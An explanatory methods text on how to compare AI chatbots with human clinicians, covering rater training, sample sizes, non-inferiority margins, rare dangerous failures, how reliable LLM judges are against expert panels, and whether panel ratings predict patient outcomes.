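Most panels need some training. In a calibration session, raters score the same practice replies separately, compare their scores and discuss why they differ. This can reveal that one rater has read the scale backwards or that two people understand "harm" differently. Few of the studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed reported enough detail to show whether raters were adequately trained.

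Raters' standards can also drift after calibration. Someone who has read 200 fluent replies may become stricter, and someone who is tired may start giving everything a 4. Researchers can detect this by repeating a few first-week replies in later batches, without telling the raters, and comparing the scores. They should also mix the model's and the professionals' replies evenly throughout the study. If the panel scored all the human replies first and then became stricter, the drift would look like a weakness in the model.

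Training can teach raters to apply the opinions of the people who run the sessions, who usually wrote the rubric and in some cases may have built the model. This happens when they settle a disagreement by explaining what a 5 is supposed to mean. Tam and colleagues recommend revising the guidelines and retraining raters until they reach a consensus, such as a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.7. This should make the scores consistent, but the final kappa is then weak evidence that clinicians would agree on their own, because the researchers would have kept retraining them until they did.

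Raters still need training, because some misunderstandings have to be corrected. Researchers should report how well raters agree both before their first discussion and after their last, and should fix the rubric before anyone scores the main set. The practice replies should include good and bad examples from both humans and models. If every example of a 5 came from a chatbot, raters could learn to treat its style as the standard of quality.

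### A study samples raters, cases and professionals

Besides the model's outputs, a comparison samples raters, cases and human professionals. The raters represent other people who could have scored the replies, the cases represent other patients' questions, and the professionals represent the rest of their profession. A different sample of any of these may change the result, and a large sample of one can't make up for a small sample of another.

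Suppose every rater scores both the model's and a professional's reply to every case, and the professionals divide the cases evenly among themselves. The uncertainty in the average gap between the model and the humans is then approximately:

variance of the gap = V(case)/cases + V(rater)/raters + V(responder)/responders + V(residual)/(cases × raters)

V(case) measures how much the gap varies between cases. For example, a model might be far ahead on questions about diet but behind on questions about grief. V(rater) measures how much the gap varies between raters, excluding their general strictness, which cancels out. V(responder) measures how much the professionals differ in quality. V(residual) covers everything else, such as lapses of attention. The standard error is the square root of the total.

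This table uses invented variances of 0.20 for cases, 0.10 for raters, 0.15 for responders and 0.60 for the residual:

| Cases | Raters | Professionals | Case term | Rater term | Responder term | Residual term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54 | 4 | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.002 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 540 | 4 | 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.038 | 0.000 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 6 | 4 | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.038 | 0.002 | 0.25 |
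| 50 | 6 | 20 | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.17 |

The first row has the same numbers of messages, raters and therapists as the Danish study, although that study's variances are unknown. Using ten times as many raters barely changes the standard error, since almost all the uncertainty comes from having so few cases and professionals. The last row needs about as much rating as the first (300 pairs of replies instead of 270) but has a much smaller standard error.

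If the model's average lead were 0.40 points, the first design would give a 95% interval of roughly −0.16 to 0.96, and the last would give 0.06 to 0.74. Only the last could rule out a tie. Both intervals should be a little wider, especially the first, because a sample of four professionals gives a poor estimate of how much professionals vary.

Adding raters sometimes helps more than adding cases, however. In the last row, the largest remaining term comes from the six raters. Doubling the panel to 12 would reduce the standard error to 0.14, while doubling the cases to 100 would reduce it only to 0.16. The best choice also depends on the metric. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulations to compare two models by how closely they reproduced human ratings. More ratings per item helped most when the metric was average error, but more items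 helped most when it was the number of items on which each model came closer to the human ratings.

Studies often have both few raters and few cases. In a review by Tam and colleagues, studies of clinical decision support systems had a median of two raters and 22 responses. Tam and colleagues recommend at least 130 responses and six raters for clinical uses, basing the number of responses on the 75th percentile of earlier studies. These targets would improve on common practice, but they aren't derived from the precision a study needs, and they don't include a number of human professionals to recruit.

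### Too few professionals

The number of professionals is easier to overlook than the number of raters or cases, because a study with hundreds of transcripts looks large even if only a few people produced the human transcripts. With the invented variances, a study with six therapists, like the Limbic study, would have a standard error of at least 0.16, no matter how many sessions the therapists held or how many clinicians read the transcripts.

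Using very few professionals also makes it unclear what a study is measuring. Wells and Windschitl argue in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that using too few examples of a category can threaten construct validity as well as generalisation. If a study's only therapist is brisk and the AI is warm, the comparison of human and AI therapy is also a comparison of brisk and warm therapy. Separating the two would take more therapists, because extra sessions with the same therapist would be brisk too.

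*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) shows that this problem limits statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real difference. In many designs, if participants respond to only a small number of items, power levels off well below 100% no matter how many participants are recruited, though many researchers assume otherwise. In one research area the paper cites, studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 targets for them to judge.

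They also suggest a way to include more cases without giving each rater more work. Suppose 30 raters each have time to score 15 cases. If everyone scores the same 15, the study covers only those, but if the researchers divide the raters into three groups of ten and give each group a different set, it covers 45. The groups should still have a few cases in common so that the researchers can check whether they use the scale in the same way.

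### Analysing the ratings

The analysis has to reflect all three samples. Many researchers average each rater's scores and then run an ordinary *t* test, which treats the cases as if no others could have been chosen. According to Judd and colleagues, this can seriously raise the rate of false positives. They recommend a mixed model, which estimates the average effect of interest together with the variation around it. For a panel comparison, it would have roughly this form:

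score = average + source + rater + case + professional + rater's own gap + case's own gap + error

"Source" is the difference between the AI and the humans, which the statistical model estimates as a single number. The statistical model treats the raters, cases and professionals as random samples and estimates how much each group varies. The two "own gap" terms allow for some raters favouring the AI more than others do, and for some cases suiting it better. Standard statistical software can fit such models, but four people are too few to estimate much about a whole profession.

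Raters and cases are "crossed" when each rater scores many cases and several raters score each case. Judd and colleagues warn that researchers sometimes analyse such data as if each rater had scored a separate set of cases (a "nested" design). Doing so ignores the variation between cases and makes the result look more certain than it is.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used 350 conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people, to simulate a comparison between two AI systems, one of which they had deliberately made worse. With 5,000 ratings, the *p*-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they ignored that the same people had rated many conversations, and 0.045 when they accounted for it. Other researchers can make this correction only if a study publishes each individual rating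 with an anonymous code for the rater, instead of just the averages.

Whether to treat raters as a random sample depends on the claim. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, explains that researchers may instead treat their raters as fixed. This gives higher reliability figures, but the scores then describe only that panel's judgments. The same applies to human raters. A hospital that wants to know whether its own six consultants approve of a chatbot can treat them as fixed, but researchers who make claims about what physicians in general prefer can't treat their raters that way.

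Researchers rarely know the variances before they begin. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small crossed pilot when choosing AI judges, and shows how to use the estimated variances to predict the standard error of a larger design. Researchers could do the same for a human panel with perhaps ten cases, five raters and five professionals. The estimates would be rough, but they would show which of the three samples most needs to be larger.

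### When is a model as good as the professionals?

If a study with the first design in the table found an average gap of exactly zero, the 95% interval would be about −0.56 to 0.56. The difference would not be statistically significant, but the model could still be half a point worse than the professionals. "No significant difference" means only that the study did not detect a difference, and small studies often miss real ones.

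Medical regulators have a better test for treatments meant to be about as good as existing ones. In its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) asks researchers to choose in advance a margin, usually written Δ, for the largest acceptable shortfall. The new treatment is shown to be non-inferior if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference (new minus old) lies above −Δ, and equivalent if the whole interval lies between −Δ and +Δ.

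If Δ is 0.3 points and the observed gap is zero, none of the four designs in the table can show non-inferiority. Even the largest, with 50 cases, six raters and 20 professionals, has an interval of about −0.34 to 0.34. Doubling its panel to 12 raters would narrow the interval to about −0.28 to 0.28, which is just narrow enough. But even if the two sides are equally good, the observed gap will vary by chance, so the study would need a standard error of about 0.11 to have about an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority. With the invented variances, a design with 100 cases, 20 raters and 40 professionals would achieve this.

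A model can pass a non-inferiority test and still be worse than the professionals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives an example in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) of a new drug whose confidence interval lies entirely on the inferior side of zero but within the margin. This result means that the new drug is less effective than the drug it is compared with, but by a small enough amount to accept.

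Much therefore depends on the margin. The FDA starts from how much better the existing drug is than a placebo, then uses clinical judgment to decide how much of that benefit the new drug must keep. Panel ratings have no obvious equivalent of a placebo comparison, so the margin has to be based on what a lower score would mean for patients. The EMA recommends consulting experts and patient representatives when clinical evidence is sparse. Researchers could show them pairs of replies whose scores differ by known amounts and ask how large the gap can be before the worse reply is unacceptable. If most objected to a gap of 0.5 but not to one of 0.2, the margin should be nearer 0.2.

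The EMA says researchers shouldn't choose a non-inferiority margin based on what their sample can achieve. If the sample is too small to demonstrate non-inferiority to the expected standard, they should admit that. The EMA also strongly discourages setting or changing the margin after seeing the data.

Careless ratings are especially dangerous in these comparisons because they can hide real differences. Drug trials can guard against the same problem by adding a placebo group. Similarly, a panel study could add deliberately flawed replies, such as ones that miss a warning sign, and check that the raters score them clearly lower. If they don't, a finding of equivalence is only weak evidence that the AI and the professionals perform equally well.

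### Rare but dangerous replies

Even a study that convincingly shows non-inferiority shows it only on average, and a responder with an excellent average can occasionally give advice that kills someone. Researchers should therefore decide in advance what counts as a dangerous failure, count those failures separately and report the number of transcripts they checked.

A model that sometimes fails can still produce a sample with no failures. If it fails with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with seeing none is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small *p*, that rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

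| To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below | Transcripts needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

By this rule, a sample of 130 responses, the size Tam and colleagues recommend, could rule out only failure rates above about 2.3%, even if every response were safe. In the Boston clinic, no supervisor had to stop any of AMIE's roughly 100 conversations with patients, but the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. If one failure occurs, researchers would need about 475 transcripts instead of 300 to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100.

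The rule works only if the transcripts are a random sample of the conversations the claim covers. Running ten vignettes 30 times each produces 300 transcripts but provides little evidence about other situations. Raters must also notice every failure. If they miss half, 300 transcripts with no reported failures rule out only failure rates above about 2%. Someone should therefore investigate any reply that even one rater flags as dangerous, since only one doctor on the panel may know that two drugs interact.

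The same arithmetic applies to the professionals' replies. If twenty doctors make no dangerous mistakes in 100 replies and a model makes one, that doesn't show that the doctors are safer. Comparing two error rates near 1 in 1,000 would require many thousands of replies from each side, far more than any panel comparison described so far collected from humans.

Researchers can reduce the burden by concentrating on the conversations where a failure would matter most. Suppose one conversation in 50 involves a risk of suicide. A random sample of 300 would include only about six of these. If researchers instead collect 300 suicide-risk conversations and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the model mishandles fewer than 1 in 100 such conversations, or fewer than 1 in 5,000 of all conversations when counting only failures of this kind. They would still need a separate sample to look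 for dangers they hadn't anticipated. Reading time is the main obstacle to using much larger samples, since a clinician spending ten minutes on each transcript would need 500 hours to check 3,000.

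## Can automated rubric grading replace the panel?

An LLM judge can score thousands of transcripts in the time a clinician needs for a few, so many researchers now use one in place of most or all of the panel. On narrow criteria that a reader can check in the transcript, such as whether a chatbot asked about suicide, good LLM judges agree with trained clinicians about as often as the clinicians agree with each other. They are less dependable on empathy and overall quality. In one 2026 study, three out of four LLM judges reversed a clear expert preference.

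### From criteria to a score

In the usual procedure, experts write a list of criteria for a conversation and give each one points. Things a good response should do earn points, and things it shouldn't do lose them. The judge reads the conversation and marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is then

score = points earned / points possible

where the points possible are the total of the positive criteria.

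In an invented example, a woman tells a chatbot that she felt better after four months on an antidepressant, so she stopped taking it on Monday. It is now Thursday, and she is dizzy and has sensations like electric shocks in her head. The chatbot says that stopping suddenly is the likely cause and that it must feel horrible. It tells her to call the doctor who prescribed the drug and lists symptoms that would need urgent help.

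| Criterion | Points | Judge's mark | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that stopping suddenly probably caused the symptoms | 6 | Met | 6 |
| Tells her to contact the doctor who prescribed the drug | 7 | Met | 7 |
| Asks whether her low mood has returned or she has thought of suicide | 8 | Not met | 0 |
| Names symptoms that need urgent care | 5 | Met | 5 |
| Acknowledges how unpleasant this is | 4 | Met | 4 |
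| Tells her what dose to take | −6 | Not met | 0 |

The chatbot earns 22 of 30 points, or 73%. Readers can see where it lost the other eight, which is an advantage over a bare rating of 4 out of 5. But 73% sounds respectable for a response that never asked the most important question. A single grading error could also raise the score to 100%, for example if the judge counted a polite "I hope you're coping" as a question about her mood.

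VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test, rates each dimension by its worst failing instead of adding up points. According to *VERA-MH*, the judge in the current version answers up to 35 questions one at a time, mostly yes or no, starting with the most serious. The first failure it finds determines that dimension's rating. In early versions, the judge received the whole rubric at once and returned only its ratings, so the developers couldn't tell why it had chosen them.

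### What a macro F1 of 0.709 means

HealthBench also uses criteria that a response either meets or doesn't. GPT-4.1 grades the responses, and Borgohain and Mariathas report that its marks have a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians' marks.

F1 combines two questions about a label such as "met". Precision is the share of the judge's "met" marks that the physicians also gave. Recall is the share of the physicians' "met" marks that the judge found. The formula is

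F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". The published figure doesn't determine the underlying counts, but this invented set of 100 marks would produce it, with physicians marking 77% as "met", as they did in HealthBench:

| | Judge says "met" | Judge says "not met" |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians say "met" | 68 | 9 |
| Physicians say "not met" | 11 | 12 |

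The judge agrees with the physicians on 80 of 100 marks but finds only 12 of the 23 failures. Its F1 is 0.87 for "met" and 0.55 for "not met", so its macro F1, the average of the two, is 0.709. A judge that always marked "met" would agree on 77 marks, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44. Macro F1 is therefore useful for identifying a judge that does well only on the common answer.

F1 has its own problems, especially with rating scales. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, point out that it penalizes a near miss as much as a total disagreement. In their data, experts' average F1 was 63.9 out of 100 on a three-point scale and 32.0 on a seven-point one, largely because the longer scale gave more ways to be slightly wrong. When they turned a seven-point scale into a yes/no label, the F1 for one comparison ranged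 from 45 to 94.7, depending on the cut-off.

An F1 of 0.709 should therefore be compared with a figure for agreement among humans. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, agreement between HealthBench's grader and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement among physicians. Those percentages are probably F1 scores or something similar, since physicians were unanimous on at least 70% of cases in every group of criteria.

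### Do judges match experts as well as experts match each other?

Four studies allow this comparison. Bentley and colleagues had GPT-4o and three other judges complete the same VERA-MH form as the clinicians. *TherapyGym* includes TherapyJudgeBench, a set of 116 simulated therapy sessions with 1,270 ratings from two practitioners of cognitive behavioural therapy. Kumar and colleagues asked three experts, a group of crowdworkers and several models to answer the same 21 questions about 200 text conversations in which one person offered another support.

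*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) studied work products such as documents, spreadsheets and slide decks rather than conversations. Experts from 44 occupations compared models' work with a professional's, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The team also built a grader from GPT-5 to make the same comparisons.

| Study | Measure | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
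|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley and colleagues | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Percentage agreement | 66% | 71% |
| *TherapyGym* | Correlation of rankings | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Weighted kappa | 0.60 | 0.58 |

In the two of four rows where the judge appears to outperform the experts, the researchers compared the judge with a combined expert rating but compared the experts only with other individuals. A combined rating contains less random error than one person's ratings, so it is easier to agree with.

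Suppose that each clinician answers a yes/no question correctly 90% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Two clinicians will agree 82% of the time. The majority answer of three clinicians will be right 97% of the time, so an equally accurate fourth clinician will agree with it 88% of the time. If an LLM judge with the same accuracy replaced the fourth clinician, comparing its 88% with the clinicians' 82% would make it seem better than they are.

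The VERA-MH data allow a fairer comparison. With three clinicians for each of the 450 ratings, clinicians disagreed with each other in 229 of 1,350 pairs, and GPT-4o disagreed with a clinician in 232 of 1,350. When Bentley and colleagues added GPT-4o as one more rater, alpha fell from 0.77 to 0.76. GPT-4o therefore rated much like another trained clinician, which is impressive for a model from 2024, but it wasn't better than one.

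The result for therapy skills needs an adjustment in the other direction, because the two averages cover different sets of skills. The 0.56 for the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, covers nine skills, while the clinicians' 0.58 covers eleven, including two that the developers dropped because clinicians agreed on them poorly. On the same nine skills, the clinicians' average is 0.61. That figure is uncertain because only about 23 sessions, a fifth of the total, had scores from both clinicians. The judge did worst on setting an agenda, where its correlation was 0.30 and the clinicians' was 0.58.

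The five-point gap for work products is also larger than it seems. Patwardhan and colleagues score a preference for the model's work as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the professional's as 0, and define agreement as 1 minus the absolute difference between two scores. A grader that called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50%. The experts scored 21 points above 50%, while the grader scored 16 points above it, about three-quarters as much. The researchers do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts, and they left out 12 of the 220 tasks because it couldn't grade them reliably.

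Less qualified people would not be a good alternative to the judge. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, crowdworkers had a median kappa of 0.33 with the experts and gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

A model can agree closely with clinicians overall and still make the errors that matter most. Of the VERA-MH ratings that clinicians' consensus rated "high potential for harm", Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 77.4% and GPT-5.2 caught 84.9%. Sonnet had the higher alpha with the consensus, at 0.82 against 0.78, so a developer who chose by alpha would have picked the judge that missed more. The percentages imply about 106 harmful ratings, of which Sonnet missed 24 and GPT-5.2 missed 16. That difference could be chance, but either number is too many for an unsupervised safety check.

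### The ceiling set by a noisy reference

Inconsistent experts can also make a judge look worse than it is. Suppose an expert's score is the opinion that experts share plus her own independent error. Her reliability, *r*, is then the share of the variance in her scores that comes from the shared opinion. The square of a correlation is also a share of variance, so even a judge that reproduced the shared opinion perfectly could not correlate with her scores above √*r*.

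With a reliability of 0.30, the ceiling is √0.30, or 0.55. Averaging several experts raises it, because the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a higher reliability for the average:

| Experts averaged | Reliability of the average | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Researchers can estimate a judge's correlation with the shared opinion by dividing its observed correlation by the ceiling. In the therapy sessions, the clinicians' correlation of 0.61 with each other implies a ceiling of about 0.78 for agreement with one clinician. The judge's observed correlation was 0.56, so its estimated correlation with the shared opinion is about 0.72. By the same reasoning, a single clinician's would be about 0.78, so the judge is somewhat worse than one clinician.

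For some qualities, experts agree too little for their ratings to validate an automated judge. In Kiuchi and colleagues' study of Japanese counselling sessions, the ICC for a single expert's ratings of softening sustain talk was 0.03. Even the average of nine experts would have a reliability of about 0.22, and a perfect judge could not be expected to exceed a correlation of 0.47 with that average. The true limit is a little higher if some experts were consistently stricter than others, because differences in strictness lower this ICC without changing a correlation.

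The formula assumes that the judge and the experts make unrelated errors. If both give extra credit for polish, their scores will correlate more strongly even though neither is assessing counselling any better. "Shared opinion" here means whatever the experts have in common, including shared mistakes.

### Inflated scores and reversed rankings

If an LLM judge scores every reply half a point too high, its scores are easy to correct. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) separates this kind of steady bias from random error, which no adjustment can remove. Three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges scored ten replies to each of 1,000 mental health messages. The LLM judges usually gave higher scores than the experts, most of all for empathy, where GPT-4o's scores were 0.82 points higher on a five-point scale.

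The automated judges ranked models well on guidance, with consistency ICCs of 0.85 to 0.95, but badly on safety, with ICCs of 0.26 to 0.69. Badawi and colleagues conclude that the judges can't yet score safety reliably. This may be partly because the models differed little on safety. The experts' average scores for the nine models ranged from 4.46 to 4.96 on safety, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 on guidance. The researchers also averaged each model's scores over all the conversations before calculating the ICCs, so even an ICC of 0.95 shows only that a judge can rank the nine models and doesn't establish that it can score a single reply.

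*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found more serious failures in LLM judges. One hundred mental health professionals rated answers to 100 questions from a counselling forum, with five professionals rating each answer. The answers came from GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the forum's own therapists. When LLM judges rated the same answers, every judge gave every source the lowest possible toxicity score, even where professionals had flagged harmful language. Most judges failed to identify any of the toxic or incorrect sentences that at least two professionals had marked. The professionals' alpha for toxicity was 0.72, so disagreement among them is unlikely to explain why the judges missed it.

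Li and colleagues stress that every judge ranked Gemini above GPT-4 for overall quality, whereas professionals put Gemini last among the models. This example is weaker than it looks, because the professionals' averages for the two models were effectively tied, at 3.26 and 3.28.

The Japanese counselling study has a much clearer reversal, with judges from 2026. Kiuchi and colleagues' experts strongly preferred GPT-4-turbo's sessions when it had a structured counselling prompt instead of a one-line instruction. These are the average scores for overall quality and for partnership, meaning how far the counsellor worked with the client as an equal:

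| Rater | Overall, one-line instruction | Overall, structured prompt | Partnership, one-line instruction | Partnership, structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 | 2.09 | 3.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | 2.61 | 4.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | 1.50 | 4.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | 2.00 | 3.19 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | 1.94 | 3.83 |

On overall quality, every judge except Gemini gave higher scores to the sessions the experts rated worse, although Opus's gap was only 0.06 points. Subtracting a constant from a judge's scores can't change which sessions score higher. With six sessions of each kind, the exact gaps are uncertain, but the experts had a large preference that the judges' scores didn't reflect.

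The judges' written reasons suggest an explanation. They often praised a respectful tone, orderly structure and quick movement towards a plan, while experts criticised the same set of sessions for directing the client and barely reflecting emotions. A judge can therefore see a counsellor as efficient for going straight to a plan, even when an expert would find the work shallow because it skips the client's feelings.

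When each judge scored the same session three times, its ICC ranged from 0.51 to 0.82 for overall quality and was at least 0.90 for partnership, so the scores were not random. High repeatability shows only that a judge scores consistently by its own standard.

### Narrow criteria help, up to a point

The judges that got overall quality wrong all got partnership right, and Claude Opus 4.8 almost matched the experts' scores. This is good evidence for replacing a general verdict with more specific ones. *VERA-MH* reaches the same conclusion and reports that splitting the rubric into separate questions made clinicians agree more with each other and with the judge.

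Kumar and colleagues' results show that automated grading works better for some rubric items than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa with the experts was 0.86 for whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more, which a reader can check by seeing whether the supporter asked questions. For whether the supporter dismissed the person's emotions, it was only 0.17, although pairs of experts reached 0.35 to 0.51. Whether a remark is dismissive often depends on context. The experts objected when one supporter said that everyone wishes things were different, because the remark treated a personal loss as ordinary.

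Specific wording can't remove all the difficulty. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed more about criteria that called for a value judgment than about factual ones, but the wording, together with the length of the criterion and the response, explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a narrow definition and an example of each of six failures, such as recommending a specific medication. A professional who checked 96 of its labels agreed with 72.9% of them.

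### Length and self-preference

A rubric that adds up points can favour long replies even if the judge makes no mistakes, because each extra paragraph is another chance to meet a positive criterion and there are usually few negative criteria to trigger. Sometimes the extra points are deserved, as when a paragraph contains a warning the patient needs. The judge may also have a length bias, giving more credit for the same content when it appears in a longer reply.

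A team can check for a bias toward longer replies by padding some replies without adding advice. It should run this check on both the automated judge and the panel and see whose scores change more, because close agreement between them may only mean that both prefer longer replies.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model or family. Patwardhan and colleagues found signs of it in their GPT-5 grader, which agreed with experts less when it graded work from capable OpenAI models. Stronger models' work was harder to tell from a professional's, which lowered agreement among the experts as well as between them and the grader. But that difficulty doesn't explain why the grader came closest to the experts' level of agreement on work from other companies' models.

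In VERA-MH, GPT-4o's ratings agreed more closely with the clinicians' consensus for conversations with GPT-4o (alpha 0.92) than for those with Gemini 3 (0.71). The GPT-4o conversations were probably easier to rate, since the clinicians also agreed with each other most about them. Favouritism is a less likely explanation, because a judge that inflated its own model's ratings would usually agree with clinicians less.

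Judges from other model families help test whether a judge favors its own family's output. In the Japanese study, the experts gave almost the same overall score to sessions by Claude 3 Opus and by GPT-4-turbo with the structured prompt (3.25 and 3.22). The two Claude judges scored the Claude sessions higher, by 0.39 and 0.56 points, but so did OpenAI's GPT-5.5, by 0.55. The gap therefore seems to reflect a tendency that the judges shared and the experts didn't, rather than self-preference.

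Bentley and colleagues suggest pooling several judges instead of letting one model evaluate itself. Pooling should reduce self-preference, but it would have had almost no effect on this shared preference. Badawi and colleagues were stricter and excluded every score that a judge gave to a model from its own family.

### Is the rubric fair to a short human reply?

Suppose the woman who stopped her antidepressant had written to her own doctor. He replies in two sentences that stopping suddenly has caused the symptoms, that she should go back to 50 mg today, and that he will phone her tomorrow. Applying the same rubric, the judge gives him 6 points for naming the cause and takes away 6 for telling her what dose to take. He doesn't tell her to contact the doctor who prescribed the drug, because he is that doctor, so he earns no points for that and scores 0 out of 30.

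The judge applied the criteria correctly, but they were written for a chatbot, which shouldn't set doses and should send people to their doctor. VERA-MH's criteria about human help and the limits of an AI also make sense for a chatbot, but researchers can't apply them unchanged to a therapist.

Human raters can apply a rubric just as unfairly when they don't know who wrote a reply. Li and colleagues asked professionals to flag advice that only a licensed professional should give. On average, they flagged 17% of the therapists' answers and 7% to 14% of the models' answers, depending on the model. The therapists were licensed, but some of the flags may still be fair because the therapists were advising strangers they had never assessed.

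A first remedy is to remove criteria that don't apply to a responder from both the points earned and the points possible. Without the two criteria about dosing and contacting the prescriber, the doctor earns 6 of 23 points, or 26%. He still loses points for not asking about her mood, but no judge can tell from his message whether he left the question out or plans to ask it on the phone.

Researchers should also base the criteria on good replies from both humans and models, and test them before use. They could ask a panel to choose the best short replies by professionals, then check that these score well. If replies that experts consider excellent score 30%, the rubric is measuring completeness, and a comparison based on it will mostly show that models write more.

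### Using the panel to correct the judge

A panel and a judge can share the work. The judge scores every conversation, and the panel scores a random sample of them without seeing the judge's scores. The sample shows how far off the judge is, and researchers use that to correct the rest:

corrected average = judge's average on everything + (panel's average − judge's average) on the sample

They have to do this separately for the model and the professionals, because the judge may be more generous to one than the other. In this invented case, the correction reverses the result:

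| | Judge's average, all replies | Judge minus panel, in the sample | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.4 | +0.9 | 3.5 |
| Professionals | 3.9 | +0.3 | 3.6 |

The gain in precision depends on how closely the judge's scores correlate with the panel's. Suppose the judge scores 2,000 conversations and the panel scores 200 of them, and both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1. The panel's scores alone would give a standard error of 0.071. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8, the corrected average has a standard error of about 0.048. The panel alone would have to score around 430 conversations to match that. If they correlate at 0.5, the corrected average is no more precise than the panel's scores alone.

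If one expert with a reliability of 0.30 scores the sample, even a perfect automated judge can't correlate above 0.55 with those scores, so it will save almost no work. Having three experts score each sampled conversation makes both the panel and the judge more useful.

This correction works for averages but not for rare dangers. If 30 of 3,000 conversations are dangerous, and a judge catches 24 of them but wrongly flags 4% of the safe ones, clinicians have about 143 flagged transcripts to read instead of 3,000. But six dangerous conversations remain among the other 2,857, and a random sample of 200 of those has about a two-thirds chance of including none of the six.

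Researchers can miss fewer failures by having clinicians read any conversation that at least one of several judges flags. The four VERA-MH judges sometimes disagreed (alpha = 0.78), so they probably didn't all miss the same failures. This approach increases false alarms, which is reasonable when the alternative is to miss someone at risk of suicide.

The panel's sample also goes out of date. A new model may write in a way that the judge scores differently, and a new version of the judge may have different biases. VERA-MH has already grown from 10 simulated users to 100 and changed its rubric since the clinicians rated those 90 conversations. Bentley and colleagues say their results apply to the earlier version and that outside researchers should validate the later ones.

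## Do higher panel ratings mean better results for the people helped?

Even when a panel and an LLM judge agree on which conversations are best, the people in those conversations may be no better off. To establish criterion validity, researchers must compare ratings with later outcomes, such as whether patients understand their diagnosis, make safer decisions or have fewer symptoms. Psychotherapy researchers have often done this for human therapists, mostly finding weak links between ratings and outcomes. Very few studies have done it for AI systems. In the largest, an AI tool improved experts' ratings of care, but researchers couldn't detect any improvement in patients' health.

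### Do patients of higher-rated therapists improve more?

Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, combined 62 studies in which trained raters scored real therapy sessions and researchers measured how patients fared. Some raters scored adherence, meaning how far the therapist used the techniques that the treatment prescribes. Others scored competence, meaning how skilfully the therapist used them. There are also earlier reviews by Webb (2010) and Zarafonitis-Müller (2014), and one by Collyer and colleagues (2019) of the *relationship between adherence, competence and outcome in psychotherapy for children and adolescents*. These are their average correlations with patients' outcomes:

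| Review | Adherence | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Webb, adults | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Zarafonitis-Müller, cognitive behavioural therapy only | Not significant | 0.24 |
| Collyer and colleagues, children and adolescents | 0.10 | Not significant |
| Power and colleagues, conventional analyses | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Power and colleagues, analyses that grouped patients by therapist | 0.04 | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.17 means competence scores account for about 3% of the variation in outcomes (0.17²). At that correlation, about 55% of patients whose therapists scored above the median would do better than the typical patient, compared with about 45% of those whose therapists scored below it.

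The last row is a fairer test in principle, because several patients of one therapist are not independent evidence about competence. But its competence figure comes from only 517 patients and has a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.21, so it doesn't show that the link disappears.

Some individual studies have found much stronger links. Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues (2012), in *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder*, had five raters score two sessions per patient on a scale written for that treatment. Higher competence scores clearly predicted greater improvement, including on a measure completed by separate assessors.

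In the study most like an AI panel comparison, *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, Bergvall, Linde and colleagues (2024) had raters score 29 Swedish therapists' competence in role-plays with a patient-actor, then followed the therapists' real patients. Most of the therapists (76%) passed the competence threshold and the patients improved considerably, but therapists' scores did not predict which patients improved more. Only 23 of the therapists treated patients in the study, so it could easily have missed a modest link. Still, it tested the same kind of inference people make when they expect a model to help patients because it did well with actors.

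### Why weak correlations are hard to interpret

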